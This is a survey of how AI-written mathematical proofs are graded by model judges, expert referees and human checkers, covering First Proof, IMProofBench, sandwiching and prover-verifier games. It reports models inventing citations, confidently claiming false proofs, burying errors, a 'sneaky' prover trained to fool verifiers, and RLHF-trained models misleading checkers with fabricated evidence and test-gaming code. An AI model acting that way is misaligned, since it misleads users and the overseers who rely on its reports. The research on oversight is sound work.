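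A marking scheme doesn't guarantee that a judge will apply every rule. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and they concluded that the model's own standards largely overrode the scheme. But the experts had marked under the first scheme, so there was no reason to expect the second to bring the model's scores closer to theirs.

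### Using several judges

A tester can run one judge several times or use different models. In ProofGrader, running o3 five times reduced the average error from 0.98 for a typical single run to 0.93, at five times the cost. Ospanov and colleagues found that taking the most common of 16 scores improved agreement by about 5% over a single score. They had set the models to vary their answers very little, which limits how much repetition can help.

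Requiring every judge to pass a proof reduces false acceptances more, but it also rejects more valid proofs. Suppose a judge finds a certain fatal flaw on 40% of its attempts and accepts a valid proof on 97%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that eight of them all miss the flaw is 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. The chance that all eight accept a valid proof is 0.97⁸, or about 78%, so the rule rejects more than a fifth of valid proofs.

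Kong and colleagues grade the proofs in AdvancedMathBench with this eight-pass rule. Their judge scored 82.1 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5. They also trained the judge on about 2,000 expert annotations, so the score reflects the training as well as the rule.

Real judges' errors are far from independent. All three judges in Grayzel's test accepted 45 of the 659 invalid proofs, compared with about 3 expected from independent judges with the same false acceptance rates. Many of the 45 were borderline proofs, for which all three judges had to round the same scores up or down. Adding the other two judges to DeepSeek-V4-Flash removed 18 of its false acceptances and caused 12 more false rejections.

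Using different models as judges isn't necessarily better than running one model several times. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decisions 85.1% of the time on average, and 88.8% of the time when a pass required three runs to agree. Which model grades best also depends on the proofs. Of Grayzel's three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate on IMO-GradingBench and the least accurate on ProofBench, while Gemma-4-31B ranked last on IMO-GradingBench and first on ProofBench.

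Using judges from several companies gives some protection against a model favouring its own work. On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average, but its scores for o3's proofs were about right. DeepSeek-R1 overrated its own proofs by 0.99 points and Gemini's by almost as much, while o3 scored its own proofs slightly too low. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism towards models from the same company after adjusting for the quality of the proofs and the strictness of each judge.

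People can also use disagreement between judges to choose which proofs to read. In Grayzel's test, exactly two of the three judges passed 108 proofs, 46 valid and 62 invalid. If a person marked those 108, about a tenth of all the proofs, and the panel decided the rest, the number of disagreements with the human marks would fall from 121 to 75. Those 75 would be the 45 invalid proofs that every judge passed and 30 valid ones that at least two judges rejected.

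### Asking for the wrong step

A judge that marks a proof wrong is more useful if it also identifies the faulty step. For example, a proof might claim that 360 has six divisors because the exponents in its prime factorization, 3, 2 and 1, multiply to 6. If the judge identifies multiplying the exponents as the error, a reader can test that rule on the number 2. Its only exponent is 1, so the rule gives one divisor, but 2 is divisible by both 1 and 2.

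Asking a judge only for the first wrong step can mislead. A proof may contain a slip in notation on the first page and a false claim on the third. A judge that stops at the slip may fail the proof for a trivial reason, or pass it because the slip is easy to fix. Kong and colleagues therefore had their experts read every proof to the end and separate repairable errors from those that invalidated the proof. This takes longer, but it shows whether a judge found an invalidating error or only a minor one.

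Having a judge list errors before it gives a score seems mostly to make it stricter. Ma and colleagues had judges first decide whether a proof was correct and identify its main errors, and then give a score from 0 to 7. This cut the average scoring error of o4-mini, which had been too generous, from 1.37 to 1.25. It made o3, which had been neither too generous nor too harsh, slightly harsh, and raised its average scoring error from 0.96 to 1.07.

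*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan et al., 2026) reports the same trade-off on research-level proofs. The challenge had eight unpublished results about formulas for constants such as π, plus two conjectures. People, mostly working with AI, sent in 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of proofs. Human reviewers judged 54 of the 137 proofs for the eight results correct.

Three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) then marked the 137 proofs using two procedures. In the shorter one, the model only gave a verdict. In the longer one, it first summarized the proof and listed its issues, did the same for any accompanying code, and received a comparison of the two. The longer procedure reduced false acceptances from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts (about 29 to 20), but the share of correct proofs that the models marked down rose from 28.4% to 35.8% (46 to 58 verdicts).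 Overall agreement with the reviewers fell from 66.2% to 63.3%.

Those reviewers used AI summaries and an AI assistant, and only one person judged each proof. They may therefore have missed some of the same errors as the models.

Another approach is to show the judge a single step without the rest of the proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a very simple formal language, so that a program could ignore small slips and find the first substantive error. Models often rejected a faulty step from their own proofs when shown it alone. A judge might likewise catch an error that it would overlook in a long, persuasive argument.

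Separating the steps is harder in ordinary prose, where a sentence may rely on a definition from two pages earlier. If the judge's input leaves out that definition, the judge may reject a valid step. A judge that receives only single steps also can't detect a missing case, because no step in the text is wrong.

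## Grading research proofs with expert referees

Usually only a specialist can judge whether a gap in a research proof matters, because mathematicians leave out what others in their field already know. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on such proofs. It held three rounds in 2026, each with ten problems that the contributors had solved but not published. The organisers had these solutions for comparison, but someone still had to read every submission.

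### February: open entry and no grading

In the first round, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas, minor theorems from papers they had not yet released. Each had a proof of at most five pages. Anyone could spend a week trying to prove them with any AI system. The organisers neither enforced limits on human help nor graded the results. They released their own proofs on 14 February and left people to discuss the submissions on a message board.

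Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that AI models gave the organisers confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof for problem 9 already existed. Outside submissions didn't seem much better. Several looked credible at first, but experts began to question them almost as soon as the answers came out.

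OpenAI posted ten proofs from an unreleased model. On 14 February its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) cut the number to five. OpenAI had thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It had consulted experts and used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs, but had still missed that this one was wrong.

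Even the five correct proofs don't show what the model could do alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts.

A month after the round, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* credited OpenAI with five proofs and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia with six, though experts still disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Other groups had built *harnesses*, software that calls a model many times and has it check drafts. These groups solved only one problem beyond the two that public models had solved in the organisers' tests.

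The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury the crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. One model's answer to Problem 1 contained a similar mistake. The problem was to determine whether a certain probability measure and a shifted copy of it are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. They are not, but the model's argument that they are relied on the claim that the measure is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one, which the answer described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". This claim is false in three dimensions, where the problem is set, though the rest of the argument followed correctly from it.

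Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, class this as an unproved premise, one of four kinds of failure they found in the problem authors' comments. A second is the invented citation. On problem 5, models cited lemmas that don't exist, and at least one seems to have made up a paper. A third is solving an easier problem than the one given, as happened on problem 3. The fourth occurred on problem 8, where the model correctly smoothed a surface near each corner but never checked that the pieces fitted together.

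To see which faults were common, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, write eight proofs for three of the problems. All eight failed. None contained a citation that they could confirm was fake, but every one relied on an important unjustified claim. They then built a tool that searches for phrases such as "standard argument" and has a model check whether the claim needs a proof. All five claims it flagged were real faults, but it missed the faults in four of the eight proofs. In most of those, Gemini had used a genuine result in a setting where it didn't apply, so there was no such phrase to find. Eight proofs from one model are too few to show how common each fault is in stronger systems.

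A reader who doesn't know the field can also object to the wrong thing. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) discusses two of Aletheia's proofs for problem 7, one valid and one with a well-hidden error about multiplicity. Specialists assume that the groups in this problem are linear, though such groups aren't always linear. A model judge that doesn't know this convention may report the missing assumption as the flaw and overlook the real one. To test whether their judge could find the real error, the researchers had to add the assumption to the text and cut a second proof that depended on the first.

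### The June redesign

The organisers ran every test themselves in the second round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and gives a verdict on each submission.

Contributors supplied problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for AI companies while taking part, and not to discuss the problems with any AI system that kept a record of the exchange. Each contributor also registered a statement in advance on how new the argument was, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. Another expert refereed each human proof.

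The contributors then tried the problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The trials left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, because OpenAI didn't offer it without keeping records. The organisers dropped two problems because their results followed quickly from published work. No model solved any of the remaining ten. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a filter like this can leave a larger share of faulty problems, which is a good reason to referee the human proofs too.

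Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further human input. It could use only publicly available models. These rules removed most of the doubts raised in February about how much of a proof was the machine's own work.

The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each submission to two or three of the 30 specialist referees. The referees could ask each other to clarify points of mathematics but had to judge for themselves. They rated each submission as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. The editors then settled on one verdict for each submission, and either of the first two ratings counted as a pass.

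The pass mark falls between minor and major revisions. When a referee wasn't sure which applied to a mathematical gap, the organisers counted the revision as minor if another expert could be trusted to fix the gap without anyone reviewing the fix. In one proof for problem 2, for instance, an unclear step followed immediately from a textbook formula. By contrast, a referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's proof for problem 10, and the editors asked for major revisions.

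This test suits research because it doesn't depend on how many lines are wrong. A proof with several slips can pass, and an otherwise correct proof can fail because of one missing paragraph. The test requires a referee who knows what a repair would involve. On problem 8, ProofCouncil presented a claim as a known fact. The referees thought the claim was probably true but couldn't find it in the literature, and they spent a long time looking for a proof. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the submission, and the editors rejected it.

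### Seventeen passes and nineteen rejections

The four systems produced 39 submissions for the ten problems; ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service. Seventeen submissions passed, three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. At least one submission passed for seven of the problems.

| System | Main model | Passes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
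| ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus, from Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness received passing grades on the same five problems as the plain OpenAI model and cost 41 times as much. Momus's score is a poor guide to Gemini's ability because Momus's developers report that timeouts or a similar fault corrupted parts of the run.

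A problem's difficulty for people did not reliably predict whether a system would solve it. Problem 6 took its two contributors four to five months, yet ChatGPT solved it for $11, and the referees found the proof essentially flawless. Problem 4 took Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

Referees repeatedly found that the systems proved routine parts in meticulous detail and hurried past the hardest step. The systems sometimes called that step standard or cited a paper that didn't contain the result. Submission 3B, from the UCLA harness, handled the easy and hard parts of a problem this way.

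Suppose you toss several coins that each land heads with probability p. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights are, the total weight of the coins that land heads is at least p with probability at least p.

Many values of p are easy to rule out. If p is above 1/2 but below 1, two coins with weight 1/2 rule it out, because both must land heads, which has probability p², less than p. If p is 0.4, three equal coins rule it out, because at least two must land heads, which has probability only 0.352. The same three coins rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. The values 1/2 and 1 work, so only those from 0 to 1/3 remain to be settled.

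The harness's proof was correct in all the easy cases. For the rest, it relied on two lemmas (a comparison theorem and an estimate for binomial probabilities) and cited published papers as support for both. The referees could not find either lemma in those papers, and they constructed a counterexample to the comparison theorem. All three referees recommended rejection.

A specialist also had reason to doubt that two short lemmas, stated without proof in ChatGPT's submission, could settle a problem this hard. The problem's contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that extending it to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. The referees also noticed that a slightly weaker version of the submission's comparison lemma would imply a form of another open conjecture.

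ProofCouncil earned a pass on this problem by claiming only a partial result. It ruled out the easy values and proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, the second of which seems to be new. So a pass in this round didn't always mean a complete solution, and the contributors didn't have one for this problem either.

Other rejected proofs would have passed a test that marked only the answer. Problem 5 was to prove or disprove that a random process has at most one long-run equilibrium distribution. ChatGPT correctly concluded that it does. But it cited a theorem as holding for every starting state when the theorem covers only almost every one, so it can fail on a set of probability zero. ChatGPT had called this the key point of the proof. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

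In contrast, rejecting Momus's proof for problem 4 took no specialist knowledge. Its first page contains two inequalities about a pair of four-dimensional boxes. If you multiply every side length by c, the left sides scale as c⁴ and the right sides as c⁵, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size.

### Citations that don't support the proof

ChatGPT's attempt at problem 4 has the clearest example of a false citation. The model quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, credited it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, who had also set the problem, and deduced the result in a few lines. Proposition 9.1 contains no such theorem.

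Citation errors can be hard to catch because the cited paper is often real and relevant. On problem 8, ChatGPT needed a long argument but instead cited several important works in the field, none of which supported its claim. On problem 10, Momus invented a definition and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting. A reader who only checks that the cited papers exist would miss these errors.

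The systems also failed to cite work they used. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 2 follows a paper by Richard Schwartz, sometimes line by line, and uses the same labels (B, T, D and H), but doesn't cite it. The referees thought a journal would reject a human author for this. The submission still passed with minor revisions, because the organisers had ruled that bad citations or writing could not push a correct, comprehensible proof below that grade. That rule makes sense for a test of mathematical ability, but it means that not all 17 passing proofs are publishable.

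Referees flagged one kind of citation problem or the other in nine of ChatGPT's ten submissions. In the October round, reviewers scored attribution separately from correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that citations had improved substantially, but reviewers judged them adequate in only four of ten solutions by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, and in seven of ProofCouncil's ten.

### Negative marks in October

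June's grading did not reward systems for admitting failure. On problem 4, ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it hadn't proved the result, while ChatGPT relied on a theorem it had made up. The editors rejected both submissions. At least five of the 19 rejected submissions included a statement that the solution was incomplete.

For the third round, the organisers added negative marks for wrong proofs, so that a system would score higher by submitting nothing. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, which tried ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 referees again graded the proofs without knowing which system had written each one.

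Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the scoring rule and the results in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a declined problem scored 0, and a submission counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. The last column below simplifies this by giving every correct submission 1 and every other submission −1.

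| System | Correct | Submitted, not correct | Declined | Simplified total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege, a set of instructions and tools that Anthropic supplied for Claude Opus 5.5, declined half of the problems. MerLean solved one more problem than Siege but would rank below it under this simplified scoring. A system that declined every problem would also beat MerLean, as well as Humanize, which ran on the downloadable model Kimi K3.

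The penalty doesn't seem to have changed much. Four of the five systems submitted a proof for every problem. Systems failed to solve a problem in 27 cases, and declined to submit a proof in only five of those, all by Siege. With a penalty of 1, submitting is worthwhile only if a system is more than 50% sure of its proof, and Humanize should have had little reason to be that sure ten times in a row.

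The penalty may explain Siege's restraint, since no system declined a problem in June. But Siege didn't take part in June, and nobody has published a run of it without the penalty. Anthropic may have built it to be cautious anyway. To find out, the organisers could run the same system twice on the same problems and mention the penalty in only one run. They would also need its discarded drafts to tell whether declining helped, because it helps only if most of those drafts are wrong. At least one system could solve each problem in the round, so Siege may have discarded a correct proof.

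In a harness, a developer may have decided in advance when the system abstains, by writing a rule that withholds any draft the checking model doubts. The penalty gives developers a reason to write such a rule, even if the underlying model is as willing to claim a proof as before. The number of correct proofs also doesn't show how candid a system was. GPT-6 Astra's three unsuccessful submissions could be false claims of success or partial solutions labelled as partial.

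By First Proof's count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil solved nine this time and passed only six in June, so First Proof presumably counts problem 6, which ProofCouncil lost to the technical fault. The problems and the pass rule were different, and the OpenAI model's increase from five to seven out of ten could easily be chance. ProofCouncil's nine is harder to attribute to luck. Its run cost $1,888, down from about $3,200.

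### Proofs with checkable questions attached

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) combines expert grading of proofs with automatic checking of final answers. The private benchmark has 77 research-level problems that each require a proof, and 129 follow-up questions whose answers a program can check. Models may search the web and use mathematical software. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades its proofs from 0 to 3, without knowing which model wrote them, and answers eight yes-or-no questions about such things as faulty logic, invented facts and useful insights.

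One problem asks for a closed formula, meaning one without a long sum, for the number of stable graphs of genus g with exactly three edges. These graphs describe ways in which a curve can degenerate. The follow-up questions ask for the number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000. One model found a closed formula and earned 3 points. Another found a formula with a sum from 1 to g and earned 2. A computer can evaluate either formula, so the follow-up answers wouldn't show which model had found the closed one.

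GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions but completely solved only an estimated 49% of the main problems. Bad proofs behind right answers may explain only part of this gap, because a follow-up can be easier than the problem it belongs to, and an accounting bug cut short five of the 39 GPT-5.4 answers that mathematicians had graded. Still, someone who looked only at the follow-up score would overestimate the quality of the model's proofs.

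The graders found fundamental misunderstandings of mathematical concepts in 10% of all solutions. Models "almost never" abstained, and when stuck they usually offered a convincing but incorrect proof. IMProofBench does not penalize wrong proofs.

### How often expert graders agree

To test their graders, Schmitt and colleagues had more than one mathematician grade some of the answers. The graders gave the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time, though two people choosing at random among the four scores would be within one point 62.5% of the time.

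Agreement on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 66.7% to 93.7%, excluding answers such as "Not Sure". The lower figure could be close to chance, since two graders who each ticked a box for 80% of the answers without reading them would agree 68% of the time. Schmitt and colleagues point out that mathematicians can reasonably differ over what is useful or insightful, but this means that counts of particular faults are less trustworthy than the scores.

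First Proof's referees agreed far more often in June. Their individual recommendations, which Jiang and colleagues reprint, show that they disagreed about whether to pass only one of the 39 submissions, the UCLA harness's proof for problem 7. Two referees would have passed it with minor revisions, and a third would have sent it back for major ones. On at least 30 submissions, every referee chose the same rating out of the four available.

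Part of the difference arises because whether a proof needs a second review is a narrower question than whether a failed attempt made minor or major progress. First Proof's referees also worked in the same building and could talk to each other, which may have made their verdicts more similar. Many submissions were also easy to classify, including Momus's nine rejections.

### The cost in people and time

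The June grading meeting lasted two days. If all 30 referees attended throughout, they spent a combined 60 working days on 39 submissions, or about a day and a half on each. At that rate, ChatGPT's ten proofs, which cost $117 to produce, took about 15 days of specialists' time to judge. This estimate excludes the work of the 17 contributors, the four editors and the experts who refereed the human proofs. According to Harvard FAS, Abouzaid considered "how hard it is to check these solutions" one of the round's main findings.

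Poor writing makes proofs harder to referee. One referee rated the UCLA harness's proof for problem 6 essentially flawless but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because it tangled technical arguments together without explaining their purpose. Other submissions proved statements that no mathematician would bother to prove, or used a word throughout without defining it. None of the proofs for problems 2 and 7 had a figure, though readers in those areas expect one. In October, a third of ProofCouncil's solutions still had negative average scores for exposition.

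First Proof gives its referees modest research funding, partly from unrestricted donations by AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. None of that money goes to the editors. The referees don't know whose proofs they are reading, and the organisers publish the reports, so outsiders can check for favouritism.

A harness can grade its own proofs for much less money than expert referees, but its grades aren't comparable to theirs. In September, Jiang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind the UCLA harness, ran a newer harness called Ansatz on the June problems. Its model verifier accepted full solutions to nine, including problem 4. No referees had read those proofs, and the human solutions had been public for three months, although Ansatz had no web access. In a separate experiment, the models that wrote the intermediate results also reviewed them, and rejected 3 of 831.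 A fresh model then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The 206 weren't a random sample, so the true share of bad results could be higher or lower than 10%, but the original reviewers had clearly accepted too many.

Expert time also limits how long a benchmark can stay up to date. Schmitt and colleagues expect gaps in IMProofBench's scores, because the mathematicians who wrote the older problems may not have time to grade each new model. First Proof avoids this by starting again with new problems and new meetings, and plans its next round for the first half of January 2027.

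## Measuring how often human checkers miss fluent errors

First Proof's referees nearly always agreed on whether a proof should pass, but that doesn't show how often they were right, since two referees who overlook the same gap can agree on a wrong verdict. To measure how many errors people miss, researchers have to give them work whose errors are already known.

### Keeping the key from the checker

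The researcher uses an answer key to mark a set of solutions right or wrong, then gives them to checkers who don't have the key. Each checker accepts or rejects each solution, and the researcher counts how many times a checker accepted a wrong solution.

The set needs right solutions too, because a checker who rejects everything never accepts a wrong one. Suppose a checker reads 20 wrong solutions and 20 right ones, and accepts 9 of the wrong ones and 16 of the right ones. The false acceptance rate is 45% and the false rejection rate is 20%.

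Researchers often make half of the solutions wrong so they have enough errors to count. Errors may be much rarer in everyday use, and a checker who seldom finds one may start to check less carefully. The false acceptance rate could then be higher than in the experiment.

Asking people whether an answer helped them doesn't measure missed errors. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had people from undergraduates to professors use three OpenAI models to help prove undergraduate theorems. Participants rated replies from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness, across 261 interactions. The two ratings usually rose together, but one GPT-4 reply got 2 for correctness ("Multiple critical maths errors") and 4 for helpfulness. It contained a theorem the participant could use and the structure of a correct proof.

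That participant had noticed the errors. One who missed them might have rated both highly, and the ratings alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Sandwiching

AI safety researchers use a similar experiment to study how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who judge the outcome. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the non-expert as someone who can't do the task or supervise the model without assistance. Researchers give the non-experts a method of supervision, such as questioning the model, and compare the result with what experts achieve or with an answer key.

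In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that many participants could have done well by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. That strategy doesn't involve catching any errors, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though they may have asked more about the harder questions.

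Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They had 192 people each answer four two-choice questions, first alone and then after questioning an OpenAI model from 2023. The model's answer was right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model every time.

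The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. They also gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that the model had right, so they lost more by disagreeing with it than they gained. Not all 72 successes came from good checking. In 20 of them, the model's replies during the conversation supported the right answer. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

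Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group did better on the questions the model got wrong, but its overall accuracy (73%) wasn't reliably higher than the other group's (69%). In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Learners with faulty tutors

Recent studies of students test subjects closer to mathematics. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that the 177 learners had an online textbook and could search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and learners earned a small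 bonus for using it correctly. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it. But those who encountered errors got only 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't, so they must have missed many of the errors. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

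The learners' own accounts help explain it. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for someone who knows little about the subject. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

Feedback that is always wrong may do less harm. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues had 252 learners solve twelve mathematics problems. Three groups got a model's feedback, which was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. A fourth group got no feedback. The always-right and always-wrong groups both improved significantly. The always-wrong group spent more time on the problems and was more confused, and Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

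The study doesn't report a significant improvement for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. This could be due to chance, but a tutor that is usually right may well be harder to check than one that is always wrong. Learners who knew more at the start were also better at recognising wrong feedback.

### What an explanation adds

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps people catch its mistakes. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates who knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve such problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 participants to each of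 five conditions.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than those who saw nothing, but no more wrong ones. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two rows could be due to chance, including the apparent benefit of seeing arguments on both sides.

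In every condition, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. A helpful rating for the reasoning was also a poor sign that the answer was right. When participants rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct.

### A group that caught most of the errors

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, got a much better result in physics. They gave 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. The students accepted wrong solutions in only 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%), so they were, if anything, too suspicious.

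These students had taken or were taking the relevant courses, and the questions tested basic concepts, so many could probably work out the answer themselves and compare it with the model's. By contrast, Li and colleagues' learners were new to statistics, and most of Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't solve the problems. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who saw an answer with no explanation, those who said they already knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who couldn't solve the problem. Knowing the subject seems to protect people better than anything else tested in these studies, but people who know the answer have the least need to ask a model.

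Deutsch and Oca's survey was also about detecting errors, which may have made students more alert to them, and it included only two wrong solutions. Both gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so a student could reject them without finding the faulty step. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well students would check a proof.

Experience with AI doesn't clearly help people catch errors. Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more frequently were worse at judging the solutions, while Li and colleagues found that people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. The two studies had different tasks and participants. Neither assigned people to use AI more or less, so other differences between the users could explain both results.

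### How training can make solutions harder to check

How a model is trained can also affect how easily people can check its work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school word problems like those in GSM8K. They first trained a model by rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, began to include several methods for each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

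Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. They excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgments. The checkers were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for right answers than on solutions from the model before that training. The time limit probably explains some of this, since nobody can read a very long solution in 45 seconds.

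To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A small *verifier* learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers told a larger *prover* to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with right solutions when helpful and wrong ones when sneaky. They trained the next round's verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, so the verifier became harder to fool with each round.

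A verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by the computing power used to train each, worked well. With a verifier a tenth of that size, training became unstable, and with one as large as the prover, solutions were hard to read.

As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training, and more of them were right. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

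The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost, and each $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25, rounds up to 4 gallons, and charges each flatmate $100. A reader checking only the method would find no error, because the steps are correct. But 1,150/400 is 2.875, so 3 gallons are enough and each flatmate should pay $75.

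In a pilot with ten checkers, people also seemed to get worse at catching the sneaky solutions in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed because everyone judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. One solves the problem, and the other learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. Solutions appeared to become easier to read without becoming less accurate, but the method still needs to be tested with human checkers.

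### Training on human approval

Many developers train models on people's ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since people sometimes approve wrong answers, a model could learn to produce errors that people like. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading comprehension and programming, not mathematics. They gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and 10 minutes to judge each program, and compared how often they accepted wrong ones before and after the model's RLHF training.

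| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Predicted human judgments of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. On the reading questions, the trained models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence. On the programming tasks, checkers mostly wrote a few simple tests, which wrong programs passed. The checkers spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the earlier work, so they weren't simply putting in less effort.

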